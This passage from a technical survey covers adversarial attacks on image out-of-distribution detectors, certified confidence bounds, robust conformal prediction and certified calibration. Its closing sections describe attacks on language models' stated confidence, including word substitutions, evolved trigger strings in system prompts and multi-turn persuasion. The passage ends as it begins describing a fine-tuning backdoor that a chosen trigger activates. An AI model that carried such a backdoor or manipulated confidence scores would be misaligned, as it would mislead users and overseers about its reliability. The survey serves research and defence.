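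With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, SaGD's AUROC averaged 0.948 over six unfamiliar datasets and six conditions (no attack and five attacks with a budget of 8/255), while ATD's averaged 0.874. AutoAttack lowered SaGD's AUROC only to 0.930.

The attacks seem to have been weak, judging by the results. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 0.873 without an attack and 0.881 under PGD. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack aimed at the detection score should never raise the AUROC. On CIFAR-10, a single-step attack did more damage than ten-step PGD, another sign that PGD was following the wrong gradient. Li and colleagues took the five attacks from a general toolbox. They label AutoAttack and a longer version of PGD as adaptive, but do not describe aiming them at the nearest-neighbour distance. An attack on the predicted label may move the features across a class boundary and still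 leave them close to the training data.

Li and colleagues' result for ATD supports this suspicion. They report an average of 0.839 under AutoAttack. Four of their six datasets also appear in ATD's own paper, where ATD scored 0.47, 0.61, 0.69 and 0.67 when PGD attacked both kinds of image. Even perfect scores on the other two datasets would raise the average to only 0.74. Unless Li and colleagues tested a much more robust copy of ATD, their attack was weaker than the one in ATD's paper.

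Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid adversarial training altogether. Their method, ROSS, works on an existing classifier and any base score that is higher for familiar images, such as softmax confidence. It makes 25 copies of the image with random noise, computes the base score S for each, and takes the median, $S_{med}$. It also measures how unstable the score is by the median absolute deviation m, which is the typical distance of the 25 scores from their median. The final score is

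$$\min(S_{95}, S_{med}) + \max(0,\, S_{med}-S_{95})\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{m}\Big)$$

Here $S_{95}$ is the value that 95 per cent of familiar images exceed, and λ is 0.05. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.6 and an image has a median score of 0.9. Its adjusted score is 1.2 if its scores are stable, with m = 0.05, and 0.975 if they vary more, with m = 0.2. An image with a median of 0.5, which is below $S_{95}$, keeps that score however stable it is, because some very strange images produce low scores that hardly vary.

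The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the largest attack budget in the tests. Noise that strong can remove much of the effect of an attack tuned to exact pixel values. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data and an attack of 8/255 raised the scores of unfamiliar images, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.038. Adding ROSS raised it to 0.527. The best version, which starts from an estimate of the distance to the decision boundaries, reached 0.588, and it scored 0.810 at 2/255. On CIFAR-100, no version exceeded 0.447 at the largest budget.

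So even the best version was only slightly better than guessing at 8/255, and the attack behind these figures did not account for the defence. It followed the gradient of the base score for 40 steps, without the noise, the median or the stability bonus. An attacker can compute gradients against ROSS, although Stoica and colleagues argue that it resists gradient attacks because it uses no gradients itself. The base score has a gradient at every noisy copy, and an attacker can average these gradients, as in the attacks on Monte Carlo dropout, to find a change that raises most of the 25 scores and therefore the median.

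Stoica and colleagues offer ROSS as a low-overhead first defence and suggest that stronger attacks may still require adversarially trained methods such as ALOE or ATOM. At 8/255, though, the ALOE model that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested scored 0.538 on attacked unfamiliar images, no better than ROSS, and the ATOM model that Meinke and colleagues tested scored close to zero on most of their main test sets.

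## Can low confidence be guaranteed?

A defence that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one, as ATOM and ACET did. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the model's confidence on an unfamiliar image stays below a stated value, however an attacker alters the image within the perturbation budget.

Researchers have also proved guarantees for familiar images. Some methods output a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, even under attack. Others limit how much an attack can damage calibration.

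### Bounding a network with intervals

A certificate needs an upper limit on the network's output over all permitted changes, which are far too many to test one by one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) finds a limit by starting with the range that each pixel value can take, then calculating lower and upper limits on every neuron's output, layer by layer.

For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, −2), no bias, and inputs of 0.5 and 0.2. With a budget of 0.1, the first input can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The second weight is negative, so the weighted sum is highest when the first input is at its maximum and the second at its minimum, which gives 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. The lowest weighted sum is 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.2. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the neuron outputs a value between 0 and 0.4.

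For a whole layer with weights W and biases b, the upper and lower limits are

$$\overline{x}_{new} = \sigma\big(W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b\big),\qquad \underline{x}_{new} = \sigma\big(W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b\big)$$

Here σ is the ReLU, $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere.

The range is exact for a single neuron but usually wider than necessary for a deep network, because IBP treats the neurons' outputs as if they varied independently. If a second neuron has the same weights and inputs as the first, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the result is always 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. The range always contains the true output, but after many layers it can be too wide to be useful.

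Developers can reduce this problem by training the network to keep its ranges narrow. Meinke and colleagues report that this gives much better guarantees than certifying an ACET model after ordinary training.

### Training on the bounds

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced a training method called GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection). GOOD lowers an upper limit on the model's confidence across all permitted alterations of an outlier, including those that an attack would miss, whereas ACET lowers confidence on the altered outliers that its attack finds.

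For each pair of classes k and l, GOOD uses IBP to compute $u_{kl}$, an upper limit on how far the logit of k can exceed the logit of l. The confidence is then at most

$$\max_k\ \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

If there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence cannot be higher than 0.23. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a GOOD model trained on CIFAR-10 had a certified upper limit on confidence of 0.227 with a perturbation budget of 0.01.

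Early in training, the limits can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore use the penalty $\log(u^2/2 + 1)$, where u is the largest of the $u_{kl}$. A limit of 1,000 gives a penalty of only 13. They also gradually increase the budget and the penalty's weight.

Their outliers came from Tiny Images, which overlaps with CIFAR-10, so training on them lowers confidence on CIFAR-10 too. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained versions by applying the full budget only to the outliers with the lowest limits in each batch and penalising the others without perturbation. The table shows how well these versions separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with a budget of 0.01.

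| Outliers trained with the full budget | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 40% | 89.5% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 90% | 90.2% | 0.817 | 0.515 | 0.496 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A larger share raised the guaranteed AUROC but made the model worse at detecting unaltered images. The AUROC under the best possible attack lies between the last two columns. For the 80 per cent version, the attacks in the original paper lowered the AUROC to 0.482, but Meinke and colleagues' own attacks on the published model lowered it only to 0.639. Although the later attacks are strong, an evaluation based on them alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

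GOOD uses a shallow network because IBP's limits become too loose in deep ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that GOOD loses almost no accuracy compared with a normally trained network of the same design, which also reached 90.1 per cent. But the shallow design itself lowers accuracy, since an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 95.0 per cent. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with OpenImages as the outliers, its accuracy was about 87 per cent. On CIFAR-100 they could not get its accuracy above 25 per cent.

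GOOD did far better when the outliers looked nothing like the familiar data. Its house-number classifier reached 96.3 per cent accuracy and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100 photographs, with a budget of 0.03. IBP training to certify the labels of familiar images had reached only 85.2 per cent accuracy on house numbers, with a smaller budget of 0.01. That training restricts the network around the images it has to tell apart, while GOOD restricts it only around outliers.

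### A classifier with a certified discriminator

ProoD, the detector that Meinke and colleagues developed, avoids GOOD's loss of accuracy by certifying a separate, smaller network. This discriminator estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is in-distribution. An ordinary deep classifier supplies the class probabilities $p(k|x,\text{in})$, and ProoD mixes them with a uniform distribution over the K classes:

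$$p(k|x) = q(x)\,p(k|x,\text{in}) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K}$$

The mixture never changes which class ranks highest, so it does not affect the classifier's predicted labels.

An attacker may be able to push the classifier's probability for some class all the way to 1, but no further. Replacing $p(k|x,\text{in})$ with 1 therefore gives a limit that holds for any classifier:

$$p(k|x) \le q(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K} = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x)$$

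With ten classes, if IBP bounds q at 0.3 within the budget, the confidence cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Only the discriminator needs a certificate, and it has one output instead of GOOD's many pairs of logits.

The discriminator has five layers with weights. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{in}}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{out}}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)}\big)\Big]$$

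where g is the discriminator's logit, so that $q = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and $\overline{g}(z)$ is IBP's upper limit on g around the outlier z. Meinke and colleagues then keep the discriminator fixed and train the classifier with outlier exposure, using the mixed probabilities in the loss. On unaltered outliers the classifier already has low confidence. The discriminator matters most when an attack has raised that confidence.

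The training assumes that familiar inputs and worst-case outliers are equally common, which makes q low even for many familiar images. To compensate, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to g (3 for CIFAR-10). This multiplies the estimated odds that an input is in-distribution by about 20, but it also weakens the certificates. In the example, the limit on q would rise from 0.3 to 0.90 and the limit on confidence from 0.37 to 0.91, high enough for an outlier to pass a threshold of 0.9.

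### Low confidence far from the data

The ReLU theorem shows that ordinary networks become certain when almost any input is scaled up far enough. ProoD avoids this by requiring all the weights in the discriminator's output layer to be negative. The layer before it consists of ReLUs, which never output a negative number, so the discriminator's logit is a constant minus a sum of non-negative terms.

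As in the proof of the ReLU theorem, an input moving along a ray from the origin eventually stays in one region, where each of those ReLU outputs changes linearly with distance. None can keep falling, because ReLU outputs can't be negative. If at least one keeps growing, g falls without limit, q tends to 0, and the confidence tends to 1/K. If g is 3 at the origin and falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, then with ten classes the confidence is at most 0.21 at distance 10 and 0.101 at distance 20.

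The proof does not cover directions in which all those outputs eventually become constant. Meinke and colleagues used gradient-based attacks from 100 random starting points to search for directions along which q stays high. In every direction they found, q eventually fell to zero.

An earlier method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), uses density models to achieve low confidence far from the data. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) fit one mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the familiar data and another to the outliers. The relative density of the two at an input determines how much weight the classifier gets against a uniform distribution, as q does in ProoD. During training, they force every bell in the outlier mixture to be wider than every bell in the familiar one, so the familiar density falls faster with distance and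 the uniform distribution eventually dominates.

In a one-dimensional example, each mixture is a single bell curve centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar data and 2 for outliers. At a distance of 3 from the centre, the familiar density is only 0.07 times the outlier density, and with ten classes the confidence cannot exceed 0.16. At a distance of 5, the maximum confidence is practically 0.10.

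CCU can also certify a whole region around an input. It assumes that an attacker who can move the input by a distance R could put it R closer to every familiar bell and R further from every outlier bell at the same time. In the example, this gives a limit of 0.15 for an input at distance 5 with R = 1, although the highest possible value is 0.104.

Meinke and Hein tested this on 200 images of uniform noise. Around each one, they found the largest region in which CCU's confidence provably stays within 10 per cent of uniform, then attacked other detectors there with 500 steps of PGD from 50 starting points. On CIFAR-10, attacked noise always scored higher than familiar photographs under softmax confidence, outlier exposure, deep ensembles and the Mahalanobis distance, so their AUROC was 0. The test favours CCU because it uses regions where CCU has a certificate, but noise should be easy to reject.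 ACET, which has no certificate, also did well, with an AUROC of 0.999.

CCU's guarantee is of little use for real photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that it gave no meaningful limit on confidence when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01. Their attack lowered CCU's AUROC on house numbers from 0.971 to 0.148. CCU's bell-shaped distributions are too simple to describe the boundary between photographs of animals and photographs of other things.

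### What the certificates achieve on real images

The table compares four models, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers from SVHN as the unfamiliar data. Meinke and colleagues trained all four with OpenImages as the outliers. The attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.01. The last three columns give the FPR95, which is the share of house numbers accepted at the usual threshold. The final column is a proven upper limit on that share.

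| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Attacked | Guaranteed | Accepted, no attack | Attacked | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| GOOD (80%) | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 | 27% | 49% | 100% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 | 77% | 84% | 85% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 | 9% | 100% | 100% |

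ProoD matches outlier exposure in accuracy and in AUROC on unaltered images. No attack within the budget can lower its AUROC below 0.533, but that guarantee is barely better than the 0.5 that guessing would give.

The guarantee also doesn't make the filter usable under attack. At the usual threshold, ProoD accepted practically all of the attacked house numbers. This is compatible with an AUROC slightly above 0.5, because about half of the familiar photographs have higher confidence than a typical attacked house number, but the threshold has to be low enough to accept nearly all of the rest.

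In 2022, Meinke and colleagues wrote that no existing method could give a useful bound on this false positive rate. The discriminator used by itself came closest. With animal photographs from ImageNet as the familiar data, its proven upper bounds were between 64 and 68 per cent for flowers, aircraft and cars. Even without an attack, it accepted more than half of those images as familiar.

ProoD's guaranteed AUROC depends heavily on the data. For the CIFAR-10 model, it was 0.461 on CIFAR-100 photographs and 0.382 on blurred noise. For the CIFAR-100 model, it was at most 0.225 on the four main test sets. The ImageNet model did better, with 0.575 on flowers and 0.674 on aircraft. Larger discriminators did not improve the guarantees.

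Attacks already bring ProoD's AUROC close to its guarantee, so better verification of the same model could raise the guarantee only slightly. Stronger guarantees would require a discriminator that better separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution images.

### Sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of one label and a confidence. The set is larger when the model is less certain. The method is designed so that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. This property is called coverage.

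To build the sets, the developer reserves some labelled images for calibration and gives each one a score, for example 1 minus the probability of its correct label. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If this is 0.80, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. For the earlier image, with probabilities of 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for ship, the set is {cat, dog}.

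If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a poor classifier, which produces larger sets.

An attack breaks this argument because the altered image no longer comes from the same source. If the attacker lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.67 to 0.15, the set leaves out the correct label. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) found that an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier reduced coverage from 90 per cent to about 30 per cent.

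To fix this, they raise the threshold by the most an attack could raise the score. They obtain this limit from randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over many copies of an image with random noise added, so a small change to the image cannot move the average much. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has Euclidean length at most δ, the smoothed score rises by at most δ/σ on the scale given by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function.

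With δ = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, the rise is at most 0.5. If the probabilities in the example are smoothed ones, the threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.84 on the new scale. Adding 0.5 raises it to 1.34, which corresponds to a score of 0.91. A label now needs a probability of only about 0.09, so "ship" just qualifies. The set then contains all three classes, so it is certain to include the correct one but gives the user no information.

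Gendler and colleagues also show how to calculate the lowest coverage that an attack could cause if the operator keeps the original threshold. An operator who finds larger sets impractical can use this figure to see how far coverage could fall below the intended level.

Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, identified a gap in this guarantee. The proof uses the exact average over all possible noise, but a computer can only estimate that average from a limited number of noisy copies, and the original method does not account for the estimation error. Bounding the error on every calibration image at once is hard. If each of 10,000 bounds holds with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent, the chance that all hold is about 0.00005.

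Yan and colleagues avoid this by using the estimate itself as the score. Ordinary calibration then accounts for the randomness in the calibration images, and only the error on the new image needs a bound. With 256 noisy copies, that bound is 0.116, and the method must apply it twice, once for the original image and once for the altered one. In the example, every label qualifies, because the cutoff rises to 1.09 and no score can exceed 1.

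This also happened in their experiments. With a target coverage of 90 per cent, the repaired method returned all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. To reduce the sets, Yan and colleagues reshaped the scores so that few of them fall between the original threshold and the raised one, without changing their order. The average set then had 2.3 labels on CIFAR-10. With further changes, it had 18.3 on CIFAR-100 and 59 on ImageNet. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the CIFAR-10 average to 1.8 labels but took much more computation.

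These guarantees cover very small changes. A change with a Euclidean length of 0.125, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each colour value by about half a brightness step.

Later methods aim for smaller sets or less computation. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) uses the whole distribution of scores over the noisy copies to get a tighter limit, and covers attackers who tamper with the calibration data. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) replaces smoothing over noisy copies with software that computes limits on a network's outputs. This allows other kinds of budget, such as a maximum change per pixel. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) needs only one certificate, for a yes-or-no version of the score.

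*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that smoothed and randomised scores also lose coverage under attack unless the threshold is raised to enlarge the prediction sets. The paper used an attack designed for smoothed scores, which worked better against them than ordinary PGD.

All these methods guarantee coverage only on average, so sets that contain the correct label 90 per cent of the time overall may do so much less often for one group of images. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* also assumes that the attacker wants the set to miss the correct label. An attacker could instead try to enlarge the sets to overwhelm human reviewers, without violating the guarantee.

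### Certified calibration

*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) extends Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, which leaves every label unchanged. The extended attack can raise or lower confidence in either the predicted or the correct label. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, it raised a ResNet-50's calibration error from 3.7 to 47.2 per cent. Under the same attack, the error of an adversarially trained version rose only from 9.0 to 13.5 per cent.

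To limit this damage, Emde and colleagues start with a smoothed classifier that has two certificates for each image. One proves that no attack within the budget can change the label, and the other gives the lowest and highest confidence such an attack could produce. From these they compute the worst possible Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. The score is worst when every correct answer has its lowest possible confidence and every wrong answer has its highest.

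Suppose a correct answer has a confidence of 0.90, which an attack could move to between 0.70 and 0.95, and a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.60, which an attack could move to between 0.55 and 0.80. The Brier score over the two answers is 0.185 before the attack and at most (0.30² + 0.80²)/2 = 0.365 after it.

Calibration error is harder to bound because it compares average confidence with accuracy in groups of images with similar confidence, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If both answers above fall into one group, the confidences that give the worst Brier score, 0.70 and 0.80, average 0.75. The accuracy is 0.50, so the calibration error is 0.25. An attacker who instead raises both confidences to their maximum increases the average to 0.875 and the error to 0.375. In a real test set, the attacker can also move images between groups.

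Emde and colleagues search for the worst combination numerically. The search may stop before it reaches the maximum, so the result, which they call the approximate certified calibration error, is an estimate and not a proven limit. Their limit on the Brier score is exact, given the two certificates.

They also use these worst cases in adversarial calibration training, which fine-tunes a classifier on images altered to make either the Brier score or the calibration error as bad as possible. The table shows the approximate certified calibration error on CIFAR-10 for the best-calibrated models among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy. Budgets are Euclidean lengths.

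| Budget | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Trained against Brier attacks | Trained against calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The training helped most at the larger budgets, where the certified values are too poor for practical use. When the error is 47 per cent, a reported confidence of 0.9 is a very poor guide to how often the model is right. On ImageNet the gains were only 1 to 2 per cent. The calibration figures also exclude every image whose label the method could not certify.

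### Which inputs each guarantee covers

| Guarantee | Inputs it covers | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD and ProoD, near an image | Unfamiliar images, each with its own computed limit | Confidence stays below that limit within the budget |
| ProoD and CCU, far away | Inputs far enough from the training data; for ProoD, in almost all directions | Confidence approaches 1/K |
| Robust conformal prediction | Familiar inputs, altered within the budget | The set contains the correct label with the chosen probability, on average |
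| Certified Brier score | A labelled test set with certified labels | The average squared error stays below a limit |

Only the first two rows concern false confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Zeng and colleagues altered a house number until the model called it an airplane with a confidence above 0.9. With the threshold from the cat example, ordinary conformal prediction would return the set {airplane} for this image, which looks like a certain answer. This would not violate the coverage guarantee, because a house number has no correct label for the set to miss. Adding labels to the set would not help, since none of them could be correct. For the same reason, the calibration certificates don't apply.

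A ProoD certificate applies to the house number, but the operator cannot look it up when the image arrives, because the proof starts from the unaltered image and the operator sees only the altered one. The operator also doesn't know whether the image is unfamiliar. Certificates are therefore mainly useful before deployment, when a developer can compute the limits for a collection of unfamiliar images and count how many stay below the threshold. That count is proven for the collection but is only an estimate for other kinds of unfamiliar image. ProoD's results on photographs and blurred noise show how much the guarantees can vary.

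## Can a language model's stated confidence be manipulated?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, much as a classifier does for its classes. But an answer usually has many tokens, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways, so developers have several ways of turning these probabilities into a confidence score.

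### Three sources of confidence

The least computationally demanding way to estimate a model's confidence is to use the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so developers usually average the logarithms of the probabilities, which here corresponds to 0.71 per token. In a variant called P(True), developers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence estimate.

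A second method is to ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measure how far the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning, then takes the entropy of the groups' total probabilities. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" belong to one group.

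Suppose ten equally probable answers are all worded differently. If all ten mean Paris, their ordinary entropy is 2.30 but their semantic entropy is 0. If six mean Paris and four mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.67. However, *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) point out that these methods miss errors that a model repeats consistently.

The third method is to ask the model for a number, such as "90%", along with its answer. This verbal confidence works with any chatbot because it requires only the text of the reply. The model generates the number as text, so it need not match the token probabilities.

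An attacker who controls the prompt can influence all three scores, since each depends on how the model responds to that prompt. Verbal confidence is the easiest for the attacker to observe because it appears in the reply. Token probabilities are visible only if the provider reveals them or the attacker has the model's weights. Measuring agreement takes perhaps ten queries for each change the attacker tries in the prompt.

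### Small changes and unfamiliar inputs in text

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness by as little as one step out of 255, but the smallest possible change to text is a whole character. Adding two letters turns "safe" into "unsafe" and can reverse the correct answer, while a complete rewording can leave it the same. Researchers therefore try to limit the change in meaning. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, require that a change leave the plausible interpretations of the text about equally likely.

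Attack programs need a measure they can compute, so they use a second model to score how similar two texts are. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains one model to replace words in another model's input, rewarding it both for lowering the probability of the correct label and for keeping the similarity high. The attack can therefore change the meaning somewhat if doing so lowers that probability enough. A fixed minimum similarity is closer to a pixel budget, but it does not guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, because the similarity model can be wrong.

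"Out-of-distribution" is also harder to define for text, where it can mean questions of a different kind from those used to set up the filter. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) set rejection thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share differed from the target. On trivia questions with Llama-3-8B, the average gap for P(True) was 0.035 when the threshold was set on other trivia and 0.255 when it was set on mathematics problems. For semantic entropy, the gap rose only from 0.035 to 0.073. Verbal confidence had large gaps in both cases, at 0.172 and 0.280.

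Asking a language model a question with no correct answer, such as one about an event that never happened, is the closest equivalent to showing an animal classifier a house number. Unlike the classifier, the language model can respond sensibly by saying that it doesn't know or that the question is mistaken. The main attack experiments used questions that have correct answers, so they mostly test confidence on familiar kinds of input.

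### Attacks on verbal confidence

In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower models' stated confidence. They mainly attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or earlier. They took 200 questions from each of three datasets: MedMCQA (medical exams), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning).

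Two of the attacks remove each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then alter the most influential words. One substitutes synonyms, and the other also makes small spelling changes. Of the two simpler attacks, one repeatedly tries random typos, and the other repeatedly tries random synonyms, swaps and deletions. All four need only the model's replies and must keep the altered question above a minimum similarity to the original.

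The random word changes lowered stated confidence by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the two main models, the three datasets and four ways of asking for confidence. They changed 42 per cent of the originally correct answers and 74 per cent of the wrong ones. The synonym attack lowered confidence by 5.8 points and changed 22 per cent of the correct answers and 35 per cent of the wrong ones. The random word changes lowered the larger models' confidence by just under 5 points.

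The table shows the random word changes applied to Llama-3-8B on the medical questions. The share of correct answers is calculated from the other percentages in the paper's table, which does not list it.

| What the prompt asks for | Correct before attack | Stated confidence before | After | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | 44.0% | 87.7% | 83.2% | 44% |
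| Reasoning, then answer and confidence | 25.5% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 86% |
| Confidence in each step, then overall | 54.5% | 58.1% | 44.3% | 47% |

Even before the attack, the model's average stated confidence with the second prompt was 89 per cent, although its answers were no more accurate than guessing among four options. Accuracy was so much lower than with the first prompt that the program reading the answers may often have failed. The third prompt gave the most accurate answers and an average confidence close to the accuracy, but confidence also fell the most under attack with this prompt. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that methods with lower average confidence are at greatest risk. An estimator that nearly always reports about 90 per cent is harder to manipulate, but it is also less useful.

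Although the attacks aimed to lower confidence, they probably also produced confident mistakes. With the first prompt, 93 of the 200 answers changed, but confidence dropped on only about 47 questions, so at least 46 answers changed with no drop in confidence. Some of these may be reasonable answers to the altered question, since deleting a word can change a question's meaning even when the similarity score stays high.

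The paper's headline figure, that attacks changed up to 100 per cent of correct answers, needs to be read with similar care. In one of the 100 per cent cases, the percentages imply that the model had answered only seven of the 200 questions correctly before the attack.

Obadinma and Zhu also searched for strings of words that lower confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's question. Their genetic algorithm starts with random words related to uncertainty, keeps the strings that lower average confidence most, and recombines and mutates them. The best strings lowered confidence by an average of 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B but only 1.6 on GPT-3.5. A version of the algorithm that produces more natural sentences lowered it by 3.4 points on Llama-3-8B and 6.7 on GPT-3.5. Random words about confidence changed it by only 0.3 and 0.8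 points, respectively.

In another experiment, Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions, starting with the most influential. Average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was missing. The remaining words give the model little basis for an answer, so this is the study's closest example of false confidence on an unfamiliar input. On a sentiment test, existing attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered stated confidence by at most 5 per cent. Obadinma and Zhu describe this as robustness, but the model becomes more overconfident if its accuracy falls and its confidence does not.

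They did not attack models to raise their confidence, and note that it has less room to rise because it is usually high already. A stated confidence of 90 per cent can rise by only 10 points, but a rise of 5 points is enough to reach a filter's threshold of 95 per cent.

Long conversations can also shift a model's stated confidence. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), researchers tried to talk models out of their answers over several rounds. When a model changed its answer, its stated confidence had usually declined step by step beforehand, and answers given with low initial confidence tended to change sooner. Asking models to state their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 model-dataset combinations.

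### Defences that alter or filter the prompt

Obadinma and Zhu tested several defences against the more natural trigger sentences. One paraphrases the prompt before it reaches the model. Another, SmoothLLM, makes randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses to them. A perplexity filter rejects prompts to which a language model assigns low probability, and LLM-Guard is a tool for detecting harmful prompts.

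The two filters missed most of the attacked prompts. Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM often changed the confidence on unattacked prompts too. With Llama-3-8B and one way of asking, paraphrasing raised average confidence on unattacked StrategyQA questions by 24.8 points. On the medical questions, with the same way of asking, paraphrasing left confidence 34.5 points below its original level for attacked prompts and 0.5 points below for unattacked ones. An operator cannot keep a fixed confidence threshold if the defence moves the scores this much.

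### Attacks on token probabilities and agreement

Bakman and colleagues tested how well 19 uncertainty estimators separated correct from wrong answers when Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini answered trivia and mathematics questions. One or two typos, or unrelated earlier messages in the conversation, made little difference to most estimators. An instruction to sound certain worsened performance more, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities, while methods based on agreement were less affected.

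This was a mild attack on agreement, because the same instruction preceded every question. The researchers wrote it by hand for Llama and found it by automated search for GPT-4o-mini. To lower semantic entropy, an attacker has to make most of the answers share a meaning, correct or not. In the example with six answers for Paris and four for Lyon, the entropy would fall from 0.67 to 0.33 if nine of the ten answers were Lyon. A false document could have this effect in a system that looks up documents before answering, since every repeated answer would draw on the same document. None of these studies optimised inputs directly against semantic entropy, so its resistance to a determined attacker is unknown.

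*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) rejects prompts when the entropy of the model's token probabilities is high, on the assumption that attacks raise it. Strong attacks on image classifiers often lowered entropy instead, and an attack like *RL-ATTACK*, which is designed to make the correct label improbable, could also lower it in a text classifier.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) tested ten confidence estimators on 11 language models with ten harmless rewordings of the instructions. Most scores barely changed when the instructions were reworded or when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. On science questions, verbal confidence scored 0.99 out of 1 for robustness to rewording and 0.03 for sensitivity to the answer. An estimator whose scores don't depend on the answer will pass any test of stability, so robustness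 alone is little evidence that a score is useful.

### Triggers planted during fine-tuning

The attacks described so far leave the model unchanged. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned the model to add a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger in the prompt. The trigger raises the model's uncertainty without changing its answer. An attacker could distribute the altered model, which behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

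The researchers fine-tuned four models, with between 7 and 34 billion parameters, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained the trigger. The training loss was

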